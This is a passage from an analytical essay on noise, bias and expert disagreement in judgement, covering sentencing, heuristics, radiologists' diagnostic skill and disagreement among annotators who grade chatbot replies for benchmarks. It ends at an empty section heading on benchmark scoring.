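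When a decision has a threshold, removing noise can do harm. Suppose doctors should order a biopsy if the risk of cancer is above 5%, and a patient's true risk is 10%. If the doctors all underestimate the risk and their estimates scatter around 4%, some of them will still order the biopsy, but none will if they all estimate exactly 4%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein reply that less noise makes a bias easier to see and therefore to correct. That seems right for a hospital that keeps checking its results, but it doesn't help the patients who come in before anyone checks.

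### What a formula needs to know

Fitting a formula to outcomes requires known outcomes. Goldberg and Dawes were interested in models of judges and equal weights because neither method needs them. But without outcomes, you lose most of the possible gain. In Goldberg's data, imitating the typical psychologist produced a gain of 0.03, compared with 0.16 from knowing the diagnoses. You also can't discover that a cue points in the opposite direction from what everyone believes.

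The outcomes in three studies from this literature were themselves people's judgements. Yu and Kuncel used supervisors' ratings, Dawes used professors' ratings, and Goldberg used psychiatric diagnoses, though only for patients whose diagnosis was clear. Noise in the outcome lowers the correlations of formulas and experts alike, so it can't easily explain why the formulas did better. Bias in the outcome is more worrying because the formula will reproduce it, as in Kahneman's example of arrests.

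Nobody can measure the right number of years for a bank robbery, but we can still turn the judges' average policy into a rule, and Clancy and colleagues publish nearly everything needed to do it. The rule starts at 84 months, adds 33 for bank robbery or subtracts 33 for fraud, adds 21 for a long criminal record or subtracts 21 for none, and so on through the other facts. One of their example cards describes a young accomplice with no record who pleaded guilty to an armed robbery in which a victim was seriously hurt and less than $1,000 was taken. The rule gives about 82 months, though Clancy and colleagues warn against comparing such numbers with real sentences. Using the rule would remove all noise, but it would also make the average opinion of 208 judges in 1979 the law and exclude any fact not on the card.

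### Discretion and dignity

Many lawyers think a court shouldn't do this. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a report by TRAC, a research centre that analyses US government records, argues that differences between judges aren't automatically unwarranted. It says that justice requires judges to consider everything about a case, and that no set of rules can replace that. But it also says that sentences for similar cases shouldn't differ widely, so it accepts that some of the variation is a fault.

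A compromise would be to settle the particular questions on which judges disagree, such as how much a guilty plea should count, and leave the rest to them. In a 1974 Federal Judicial Center study, however, judges disagreed about some of the issues in the cases, but these disagreements had no noticeable effect on the extent of the disparity. Clancy and colleagues' later finding about robbery and fraud is more hopeful for this compromise. If the 1974 result is right, though, only a rule that limits the sentence itself would reduce disparity much, and judges resent that kind of rule most. The federal guidelines of the 1980s limited sentences in this way, confining judges to a fairly narrow range for each case until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005.

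People judged by formulas often dislike them too. Yu and Kuncel cite surveys in which people called mechanical methods impersonal, unfair and even unethical. This dislike is partly a practical problem, since a formula that managers refuse to use won't improve any decisions. It is also a moral objection, because someone facing prison may reasonably want to be heard by a person who can be persuaded.

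Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein reply that a lottery isn't very respectful either. A defendant who gets five extra years because of which courtroom the case was assigned to has not received individual attention worth protecting. They also concede more in *Noise* than Kahneman did in 2017, accepting that removing all noise isn't always worthwhile, that rigid rules can discard information only the judge has, and that professionals need to feel that a decision is their own. They say the guidelines reduced noise but failed partly for this last reason. Algorithms remain one of their remedies, with bail decisions as a leading example, but much of the book is about decision hygiene, their term for procedures that reduce noise and leave people in charge. For example, judges might assess each aspect of a case separately before forming an overall view, or several might judge independently and then average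 their answers.

Yu and Kuncel reach a similar position from the evidence on hiring. They are reluctant to hand the whole decision to a formula, and suggest, for example, that experts choose the weights and let a formula apply them. An expert could also step in when something unusual turns up. Psychologists call this a broken-leg case, after an example of Meehl's. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. However, experts see such exceptions too often. They find red flags compelling, and when they are free to overrule a formula, they tend to do so in many cases where it was right.

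## The case for expert intuition and simple heuristics

The experts who were outperformed by formulas were mostly clinical psychologists, admissions committees and assessors of job candidates. Psychologists who study fire commanders, nurses or chess masters tend to think much more highly of expert judgement. Others defend heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use to answer a hard question from a small part of the relevant information.

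### How a shortcut produces bias or noise

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) thought that heuristics were generally "quite useful" but sometimes led to severe and systematic errors. In one of their examples, people treat blur as a sign of distance because distant objects look blurrier. This usually works, but on a hazy day a mountain looks further away than it is, and on a very clear day it looks nearer.

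Everyone who judges the distance to a mountain on a hazy day makes much the same mistake. This shared error is bias, so a noise audit would not detect it. Averaging over hazy and clear days could also hide the bias, because the overestimates would cancel the underestimates. It is safer to calculate bias separately for each type of case.

The 1974 article never defined a heuristic. Kahneman later worked out a definition with the psychologist Shane Frederick, which he gives in the online text of his Nobel lecture (Kahneman, 2018). When people assess something difficult, they often assess something related that comes to mind more easily, and usually don't notice the switch. Kahneman and Frederick call this attribute substitution.

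One test of the idea used a sketch of a fictitious graduate student called Tom W., who was orderly, rather dull and fond of corny puns. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each, and a second group estimated how many students each field had. Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the smaller fields, and resemblance and estimated size had a correlation of −0.65. A third group, of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them, after being told that the sketch came from dubious tests he had taken in high school. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the resemblance ranking, but with such poor evidence they should have relied mainly on the sizes of the fields, which would have made the correlation negative.

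Correlations between group averages can hide disagreement among individuals, but Kahneman points out that the average ranks were far apart, which happens only when people largely agree. If everyone had ranked the fields at random, every field would have averaged about fifth. The students made the same error because they made the same substitution.

People don't always substitute the same question, though. In another study that Kahneman describes, college students reported how happy they were with life and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66, apparently because students used their feelings about their love lives to judge their overall happiness.

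The same process could make judges disagree. Suppose two managers rate the same employee, and one has just read a customer's complaint while the other has just seen good sales figures. If each of them rates whatever is freshest in mind, they are answering different questions, and the difference between their ratings is noise.

Anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting value, can also produce either kind of error. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10, and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. (Under the later definition anchoring isn't a heuristic, because nobody substitutes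 one attribute for another.)

A shared anchor shifts everyone's estimates in the same direction, which is bias, but if each person spins the wheel separately, the estimates scatter, which is noise. An insurer that printed a suggested premium on every file would probably make its underwriters agree more, even if the suggestion was badly wrong.

Another of their experiments shows both errors at once. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds isn't enough to finish, so the students probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

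If we treat the two medians as two judges, their average is about 39,000 too low, and each is only about 870 away from that average. They differ by 126% on the measure used in the insurance audit, more than twice the underwriters' figure. Yet bias² is about 2,000 times noise², so an audit that measures only disagreement would have missed nearly all of the error.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, object that Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics are too vague to test. Researchers have used "representativeness", or judging probability by resemblance, to explain both why gamblers expect black after a run of reds and why basketball fans expect another basket after a run of baskets. A theory that can explain opposite expectations doesn't predict much. This is a fair criticism of explanations researchers made up after seeing the results, but less so of the Tom W. study, where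 one group's rankings of resemblance closely matched another group's rankings of probability.

### Fire commanders and nurses

The psychologist Gary Klein studied people who make decisions at work under time pressure. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed fire crew commanders and found that they usually considered only one possible action, not the two the researchers had expected them to compare.

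In Kahneman and Klein's account in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the commander recognises a familiar type of fire, and a plausible action comes to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out, and if it seems to work, the crew does it. If the commander sees a problem, he or she tries to modify the plan, and moves on to the next most plausible action only if that fails. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. It is fast because the commander never ranks a list of options, but it depends on a large store of patterns from more than ten years of real and imagined fires. Researchers have estimated that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

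In another study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them in detail about particular incidents and found that they were using a range of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used these signs to train new nurses.

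Contests between experts and formulas would not measure this kind of skill, because nobody could have included the unpublished signs in a formula before the nurses described them.

However, Klein's approach is better at describing how good experts decide than at measuring how often they are right. Researchers in his field usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. A fire commander might count as an expert, for example, because other firefighters say that a fire would have spread less if that commander had been there. Kahneman and Klein accept that someone can be better than a novice and still worse than a formula. The method also does not show whether two good commanders would choose the same action at the same fire. They might well choose differently, since each learned from different fires.

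### Why ignoring information can reduce error

Gigerenzer and Brighton agree that heuristics are biased, but argue that a biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Their main example is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities has more people, you start with the most reliable cue you know, perhaps whether the city has a soccer team in the top league. If only one city has a team, you choose that city and stop. Otherwise you go to the next most reliable cue, and so on.

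Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared this rule with two methods that use all the cues. They used 20 sets of real data, on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from part of the data and then made predictions about the rest:

| | Cues used (average) | Correct on data already seen | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
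| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did best on the data it had already seen and worst on new data, where take-the-best beat it by three percentage points. That lead is small, but when Gigerenzer's group asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, they expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result with an equation from statistics:

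total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose a shop sells an average of 12 bicycles a week, with a standard deviation of 3, and the average shop in its chain sells 10. A new manager who has seen one week's sales wants to estimate the shop's long-run average. Using that week's figure has no bias, because it is right on average, but it has a variance of 9, because another week would have given a different figure. Ignoring the data and guessing 10 has a bias of −2 and no variance, so its squared error is only 4. After nine weeks, the average of the shop's own sales has a variance of 1 and becomes the better estimate. If the manager wants to predict sales in one particular week, unpredictable variation in sales adds a squared error of 9 to both methods, which is the "noise" in the equation.

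Kahneman's error equation looks similar, but its noise is the disagreement between judges of the same case. Gigerenzer and Brighton's variance is the variation across samples of data that one learner might have seen. If ten managers all use the same week's figure, there is no noise between them, but the variance is still 9. If each manager uses a different week's figure, the variance shows up as disagreement between them, with a standard deviation of 3 bicycles. Some of the noise among experts may arise this way, because they learned from different cases.

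Once someone has fixed the order of the cues, take-the-best always gives the same answer to the same question, so it is a form of mechanical prediction. The argument therefore supports simple rules much more than unaided intuition, and Kahneman could accept most of it. It supports expert judgement only if experts use such rules, and some do. Experienced retail managers often treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase, and in one study this rule was more accurate than a complicated statistical model. But *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that most people rely on heuristics of this type.

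Regression also had a hard task in these tests. The dropout data covered only 57 schools and had 18 cues, so regression had to estimate 18 weights from fewer than 30 of them. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, is not surprised that it did badly. Gigerenzer and Brighton say that simple rules do best when data are scarce or noisy, and take-the-best lost to a more complex version of itself in one of their simulations. But in a noisy field, data can remain too scarce for a long time. Another study they cite compared 14 sophisticated investment models with dividing the money equally. Even with ten years of stock data to learn from, none of the models consistently earned better returns.

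### When Kahneman and Klein trust an expert

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but after working together for several years on their 2009 article, they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably go with particular outcomes. The expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

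A neonatal nurse meets both conditions. Infections cause early signs before the illness becomes obvious, and the nurse sees many babies and soon finds out which ones were ill. A stock picker fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Decades of practice don't help when there is almost nothing to learn. Stock pickers do get clear feedback, but much of it reflects luck, which can make them overconfident.

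Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that particular patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise in professions such as livestock judging, test piloting and accounting. It found poor performance among clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and people who select staff. This second list includes most of the professions that supplied the evidence for replacing judgement with rules. Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas outperform people mainly where the cues are weak, because formulas detect weak cues better and apply them consistently. They also expect formulas to do better in extremely regular environments,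 where people's attention occasionally lapses. But building a formula requires a reliable measure of success, many similar cases and fairly stable conditions, so there is often no formula to use instead of an expert.

Nurses, doctors and auditors were on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging how much customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. It makes more sense to ask whether someone is an expert at a particular task than whether they are an expert in general.

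Experts can't easily tell by introspection which tasks these are. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Daniel Kahneman*, he said that intuitions without expertise behind them "feel just the same" as good ones. He also said that experience didn't reduce the disagreement among the insurance company's underwriters. This would fit the two conditions if underwriters get poor feedback, which seems likely when a policy can run for years without a claim.

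The conditions are harder to apply than they look. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasting practically impossible, largely because the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than newspaper readers. But if we call an environment irregular because experts fail in it, we can't then use its irregularity to explain why they fail. A better test is whether anything predicts the outcome. In Goldberg's study of psychiatric patients, the formula based on known diagnoses was much more accurate than the typical psychologist. The test scores therefore contained valid cues, so an irregular environment can't fully explain the psychologists' errors. Poor feedback may have contributed.

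### Why the same person answers differently

Unlike Klein and Gigerenzer, who don't defend occasion noise, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Noise in Cognition* (2025) that it is a useful part of how the mind works.

When people choose twice between the same two gambles, and the gambles are about equally good, they reverse their choice about 25% of the time. People drift towards safer gambles as they repeat the task, but more than 14% of choices remain inconsistent after allowing for this. When one gamble is at least as good as the other in every respect, they reverse their choice only 2% to 5% of the time. Careless key presses would affect both kinds of choice equally, so most of the inconsistency must have another cause. In another experiment, people combined several visual clues, and researchers attributed two-thirds of the noise in their behaviour to randomness in the reasoning itself.

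Sanborn and colleagues think the mind reasons by sampling. It can't work out the probability of every possible explanation, so it considers one at a time and keeps moving between them. In a common version of the method, the mind always moves to a more probable explanation, and sometimes to a less probable one. Suppose a doctor thinks an illness is either flu or pneumonia, and that flu is three times as likely. When considering pneumonia, the doctor always moves to flu next, but when considering flu, the doctor moves to pneumonia only a third of the time. In the long run, the doctor spends three-quarters of the time on flu, which matches its probability, without ever calculating it.

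The occasional moves to less likely explanations stop the mind from settling too early on one that merely looks good. They also help people take many small risks into account. If a flock of geese is crossing the road, a driver is unlikely to hit any particular goose, but should still brake. Sampling can also explain anchoring, because a short run of samples stays close to where it began.

The best evidence for the theory is the distinctive structure of human noise. When people tried to press a key 1,000 times at three-second intervals, the time between presses usually changed a little from one interval to the next but occasionally changed a lot. Some sampling methods produce this pattern, but independent random errors that follow a bell curve don't.

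Even if the theory is right, noise in the final answer is still error when the question has one right answer. Sampling helps a doctor think of pneumonia, but a patient gains nothing from a diagnosis that depends on which illness the doctor happened to consider last. Sanborn and colleagues accept that too much noise is harmful in driving, and that the best surgeons are valuable partly because their noise is low. Most of their evidence comes from simple laboratory tasks, not professional work. The theory does suggest a practical way to reduce noise by asking the same person again after a delay and averaging the two answers.

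*Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026) reviews a related idea in economics, starting from the hypothesis that limited mental resources force the brain to represent information imprecisely. The brain makes up for this by combining each vague impression with what it already expects, and the resulting biases may be the best response to the imprecision.

For example, suppose the right premiums for a type of policy average $10,000, with a standard deviation of $2,000. An underwriter's impressions of each policy are unbiased, but they vary around the right premium with a standard deviation of $2,000 too. If both follow bell curves, the underwriter should quote a price halfway between the impression and $10,000. A policy that ought to cost $14,000 will then get an average quote of $12,000, which is a bias. But repeated quotes for the same policy will have a standard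 deviation of only $1,000 instead of $2,000, and the mean squared error over all policies will be halved.

In this model the bias exists because of the noise, so clearer information would reduce both. *Noise and Bias*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, mentions recent work suggesting that some famous biases may be just regularities in the noise. Oprea and Woodford also argue that the brain uses its limited resources where they seem most useful, so the size of a bias can depend on apparently irrelevant details. However, an organisation may be able to do better than a bias that is optimal for someone with a vague impression, because it can often give its staff more time or a second opinion.

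### Whose labels deserve trust

By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, neither the right degree nor many years of experience is enough to qualify someone to write a benchmark's answer key, and labellers' confidence is weak evidence of their accuracy. The benchmark's developer should ask what the labellers have had a chance to learn about the particular task. A radiologist who regularly receives biopsy results gets good feedback on which lumps are cancer, but may rarely find out whether it was wise to tell a patient to wait six months.

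A developer could get the most direct evidence by mixing in cases with known outcomes, without telling the labellers which ones they are. This would measure each labeller's accuracy on the task itself, and repeating some of the cases would measure occasion noise. A study could also compare labellers with equal experience but different amounts of feedback. If Kahneman and Klein are right, those with more feedback should be more accurate, at least on tasks where a formula or another method can predict the outcome. If years of practice improve accuracy just as much without feedback, their second condition is wrong or incomplete.

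None of this works for a task with no known outcomes, such as grading essays. Graders get their feedback from teachers and colleagues, so they learn to agree with them. High agreement among graders may reflect their shared training, and it can't show whether that training was right.

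## The case that disagreement between experts carries information

Suppose two doctors look at the same X-ray. One prescribes antibiotics for pneumonia, and the other sends the patient home. A noise audit counts this as a disagreement, but it could have several causes. One doctor may be better at reading X-rays. Or both may estimate a 12% chance of pneumonia, but one treats anyone above 10% while the other waits for 15%. Or the image may be so unclear that equally good doctors with the same values would disagree about it.

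Each explanation calls for a different response. Differences in skill call for training or a second reader, and differences in values call for a discussion about how much risk to accept. If the image is ambiguous, the doctors need another test. Defenders of disagreement argue that a single figure for noise throws this information away. (Mood and fatigue also make doctors disagree, but hardly anyone defends that.)

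### Radiologists and missed pneumonia

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) used records from the US Veterans Health Administration to separate radiologists' skill from their values. They studied about 4.7 million chest X-rays from emergency departments between 1999 and 2015, read by 3,199 radiologists. An X-ray usually goes to whoever is on call, so the choice of radiologist is close to random once you allow for the place and time, which economists call quasi-random assignment. The researchers checked this against 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. They found small imbalances overall and almost none in 44 of the 104 local units, where their main result was slightly stronger.

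Each radiologist read different X-rays, so this was not a noise audit. But if patients were assigned nearly at random, the radiologists' patients were about equally ill on average, so differences in the radiologists' diagnosis rates are level noise. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the share diagnosed with pneumonia from 8.9% to 12.3%.

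Doctors often cannot tell whether a patient had pneumonia once the patient has taken antibiotics. Untreated patients who have it tend to get worse and come back. Chan and colleagues therefore counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and received one within the next 10 days. The share of patients with a missed pneumonia ranged from 0.2% for radiologists at the 10th percentile to 1.8% for those at the 90th.

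Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, by about 29 for every 100 extra diagnoses. If they were equally skilled and differed only in caution, a more cautious radiologist would diagnose everyone a less cautious one would, plus some others, and would miss the same number of cases or fewer. So the radiologists who diagnosed more must also have been less accurate.

To explain why less accurate radiologists diagnose more, Chan and colleagues built a model in which each radiologist weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of an unnecessary diagnosis. They estimated that the average radiologist considers a miss 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. At that ratio, if the chance of pneumonia is p, diagnosing it is worthwhile when 6.7 × p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 13%. Less skilled radiologists are left with more doubtful patients because they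 can't rule pneumonia out with confidence as often as skilled ones can, and they diagnose many of these patients to be safe.

The radiologists' values differed less than you might expect. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the relative harm of a miss ranged from 5.6 to 7.9, which corresponds to treating patients above a 15% or an 11% chance of pneumonia. Skill, measured as the correlation between what a radiologist perceives and the patient's true condition, ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. When Chan and colleagues gave all their simulated radiologists the same skill, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same values instead reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. (These are separate simulations, so the percentages don't have to add up to 100%.)

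Chan and colleagues also used the model to compare policies. They scored each one on a scale where current practice is 0% and a world without misses or false alarms is 100%:

| Policy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| The same diagnostic threshold for everyone | −0.2% |
| The best threshold for each radiologist's skill | 0.4% |
| Raise the least skilled to the 25th percentile | 5.9% |
| Raise the less skilled half to the median | 14.4% |
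| Raise everyone below the 75th percentile to that level | 26.5% |
| Combine the readings of two radiologists | 34.8% |

The first two results are statistically indistinguishable from zero. A uniform threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, because it stops unsure radiologists from flagging patients as a precaution. Agreeing on a threshold would achieve almost nothing here, though it seems an obvious remedy when some doctors flag far more patients than others.

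The exact percentages depend on the model, since nobody observed the false alarms directly. The model's measure of radiologists' values also includes their mistaken beliefs about their own skill. The finding that radiologists who diagnose more cases also miss more is much more reliable, because it depends mainly on the nearly random assignment.

This study shows that making experts agree can leave most of the error in place, but I don't think it refutes Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Differences in skill are still error, and the most effective policy in the table, combining independent judgements, is one they recommend. The 34.8% figure for that policy is an upper bound, because it assumes that the two readers' errors are unrelated.

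### Why some researchers keep every label

In machine learning, the argument for keeping disagreement began mainly with ambiguity. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked people which relation a sentence expresses between two medical terms. For a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Another sentence says that when antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. It only implies that antibiotics treat the disease, and the annotators split, mostly between "treats" and "prevents". The split shows that the second sentence makes a poor test question for a machine.

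Aroyo and Welty therefore recommend recording how many annotators chose each answer and giving clear sentences more weight. In their experiments, the proportions stabilised at about 15 annotators per sentence.

They are wary of writing more detailed instructions, the usual remedy for low agreement. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the capital counts as placing her in the capital. Such a rule can make annotators agree without making their answers any better.

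Using medical experts didn't solve the problem either, because they agreed on only 30% of the sentences. They often marked a relation they knew to be true even when the sentence didn't express it.

Later work extended the argument to tasks where people disagree because of their values, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained models to predict each annotator's labels separately instead of only the majority's. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued that researchers should account for the variation when collecting data and when training and evaluating models. In a review of research from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) called the usual practice a "consensus trap".

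A majority vote can completely hide consistent disagreement from a minority. Suppose five people rate 100 chatbot replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and 40 of the replies don't mention that the user is talking to an AI. Three raters accept all 100, and the other two reject those 40. The majority vote accepts all 100, as it would if nobody had objected.

Now suppose the two dissenters have no standard, and each rejects 40 replies at random. The majority vote is still 100 acceptances, but the dissenters now agree with each other on only about 52 replies, instead of all 100. Only someone with the individual labels can tell the two cases apart. Adding raters doesn't change the majority vote if they split in the same proportion, because 300 people outvote 200 just as three outvote two.

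Keeping the labels doesn't make the minority right. Aroyo and Welty go too far when they call truth outside mathematics "entirely relative", since whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on how many radiologists see it. Their own method also rejects some disagreement. They label an annotator low quality if that person consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other annotator. This catches people who click at random, but it would also catch a lone expert who is right. In the chatbot example, the two strict raters would probably pass the check because they agree with each other, but one strict rater alone might not.

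### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Developers often rely on doctors to grade health chatbots. OpenAI did this for its HealthBench benchmark, and the doctors disagreed. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons for this kind of disagreement. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or ADHD, and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three psychiatrists practised with the scoring guide together for 90 minutes. Each then separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

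The reliability of one psychiatrist's score ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. With all the scores pooled, it was 0.27, so only about a quarter of the variance reflected differences between replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the reliability to 0.53. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies to suicidal users than about replies concerning ADHD.

Jafari and colleagues concluded from interviews that the psychiatrists held "coherent but incompatible" clinical frameworks. Psychiatrist A looked first for direct harm, B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and C emphasised cultural context.

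The best evidence for this conclusion is the boundaries score, which measures how clearly a reply communicates the chatbot's limits. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Of the 170 replies that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2. C explained in the interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C applied the same standard hundreds of times, so a bad day doesn't explain the low scores.

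This is less clearly a disagreement about psychiatry. The scoring guide describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and a 4 as having a clear statement of the chatbot's role, so C may have read it more literally than A. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, and worry that it would only make the experts conform. But rewriting two lines of the guide would be an easy way to test whether its wording caused the disagreement.

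Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks, because a large difference in strictness between experts can be enough to make Krippendorff's alpha negative. If two psychiatrists gave every reply a 4 and the third gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, although their scores never moved in opposite directions. The alpha of −0.20 for boundaries therefore doesn't establish what Jafari and colleagues infer from it, that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others tended to score it low.

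C gave the highest scores on the harm scales, where a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C thought the replies were the least harmful. But Jafari and colleagues also describe C as seeing the replies as both the least adequate and the most harmful, and take this as a sign of a unified outlook. A psychiatrist can coherently think that a reply is harmless and still inadequate, but this isn't the outlook they describe.

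For most of the other qualities, the study shows only low agreement. The three psychiatrists' average scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.2, so most replies were fairly good. Reliability is lower when cases are this similar, and the scores typically differed from their average by only about half a point. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement would remain if they scored the replies again. Each framework was also held by only one psychiatrist, so the study can't separate the effect of a framework from that person's habits.

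### Nine experts and a model that tries to imitate them

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce individual experts' judgements. The experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents. They scored six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

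With no information about an expert, the model matched that expert's exact score between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Training it on a small number of the expert's own scores improved the match for all nine experts, to between 22% and 46%. The model therefore learned something about each expert, which may have been a real standard or only a habit of giving mostly 3s or mostly 4s.

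When Lin and colleagues added experts' written scoring criteria to a model that already had a description of each expert's background, the model matched seven of the nine experts less closely and only one more closely. They added the information through model editing, which makes small targeted changes to a model. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can't fully put their judgement into words, or that the criteria, which they collected after the scoring, were partly rationalisations. Either would make stated reasons weaker evidence that a disagreement is principled. But the model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might have made better use of the criteria.

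About three months later, Lin and colleagues asked the experts to score some proposals again. The scores stayed the same in 37.5% of cases, rose by one point in 37.5% and fell by one point in 25%. The mean squared difference is therefore 0.625. Half of that is the occasion noise variance, which gives occasion noise of about 0.56 points if none of the experts had deliberately changed their standards. This estimate is very uncertain because there may have been as few as eight repeated scores. Lin and colleagues don't give the number, but all three percentages are exact eighths.

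Lin and colleagues argue that disagreement between experts can reflect legitimate diversity in professional judgement. It can, but their results don't show that it does here, and are better evidence that individual experts' scores were unstable. They don't report how closely the nine experts agreed with one another, so we can't tell whether the experts differed more from each other than from their own earlier scores.

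### Why good reasons may not justify a lottery

Even if every expert has good reasons, the person being judged can still object. A patient whose pneumonia goes untreated is not helped by the radiologist's defensible view of how many false alarms to accept. The same is true of a defendant assigned to a harsh judge with a coherent philosophy of punishment. On this view, experts should debate the standard before the cases arrive, and then all apply the same one.

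I find this convincing for differences in values, at least where a court or hospital has to make one decision about one person. It's a less convincing argument for uniform behaviour when skill differs, since a common threshold didn't help the radiologists' patients overall. Uniformity can also hide mistakes, because comparing experts doesn't expose errors they all make. Chan and colleagues could identify which radiologists were missing pneumonia only because the radiologists behaved differently and patients reached them more or less at random.

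A benchmark can report one score for each standard, whereas a court has to give a single verdict. In the example with five raters, the 100 replies would score 100% by the lenient standard and 60% by the strict one, and readers could decide which they cared about.

A chatbot's developer still has to choose how it should behave, and averaging the ratings is also a choice. If psychiatrist A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3. The scoring guide defines a 3 as a reply that has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist thinks that describes the reply.

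### How to tell the explanations apart

A better study would start by repeating some cases to measure occasion noise. If experts disagree with themselves about as much as with each other, stable principles can explain little of the disagreement between them. If each expert gives nearly the same answers again and the differences between experts remain, occasion noise can't be the main explanation. Stable answers don't prove that a difference is principled, though, because a radiologist can misread the same kind of shadow every time.

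The experts should also write down their standards before they see any cases, so that the standards can't be rationalisations of their scores. Each expert could then score some replies by a colleague's standard. If C can reproduce A's scores by following A's standard, the two see the same things in a reply and differ only in what they want from it. If C can't, they probably read the replies differently, or A's written standard leaves out part of how A scores.

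For decisions with a measurable outcome, each expert should give a probability as well as a recommendation. If two radiologists both write "12%" but disagree about antibiotics, they have different thresholds for prescribing them. If one writes "5%" and the other "40%", they disagree about the facts, and following up enough patients will show whose probabilities are more accurate. Disagreement caused by ambiguity should shrink when the experts get more information, such as a CT scan.

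Outcomes are much harder to obtain for chatbot replies, because whether a user gets better depends on far more than one message. Researchers could at least record whether users sought help afterwards. That would test B's belief that a cold but safe reply puts people off, though it couldn't settle how much risk a chatbot should take to keep someone talking.

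## How far expert disagreement limits what a benchmark can measure

Most benchmarks accept only one answer to each question as correct. If experts supply those answers, some of those answers will be wrong, and a machine that is always right will lose marks. How much this distorts machines' scores depends on how often the experts err, whether they make the same mistakes as each other, and whether the machines make those mistakes too.

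### Yes-or-no cases with independent errors

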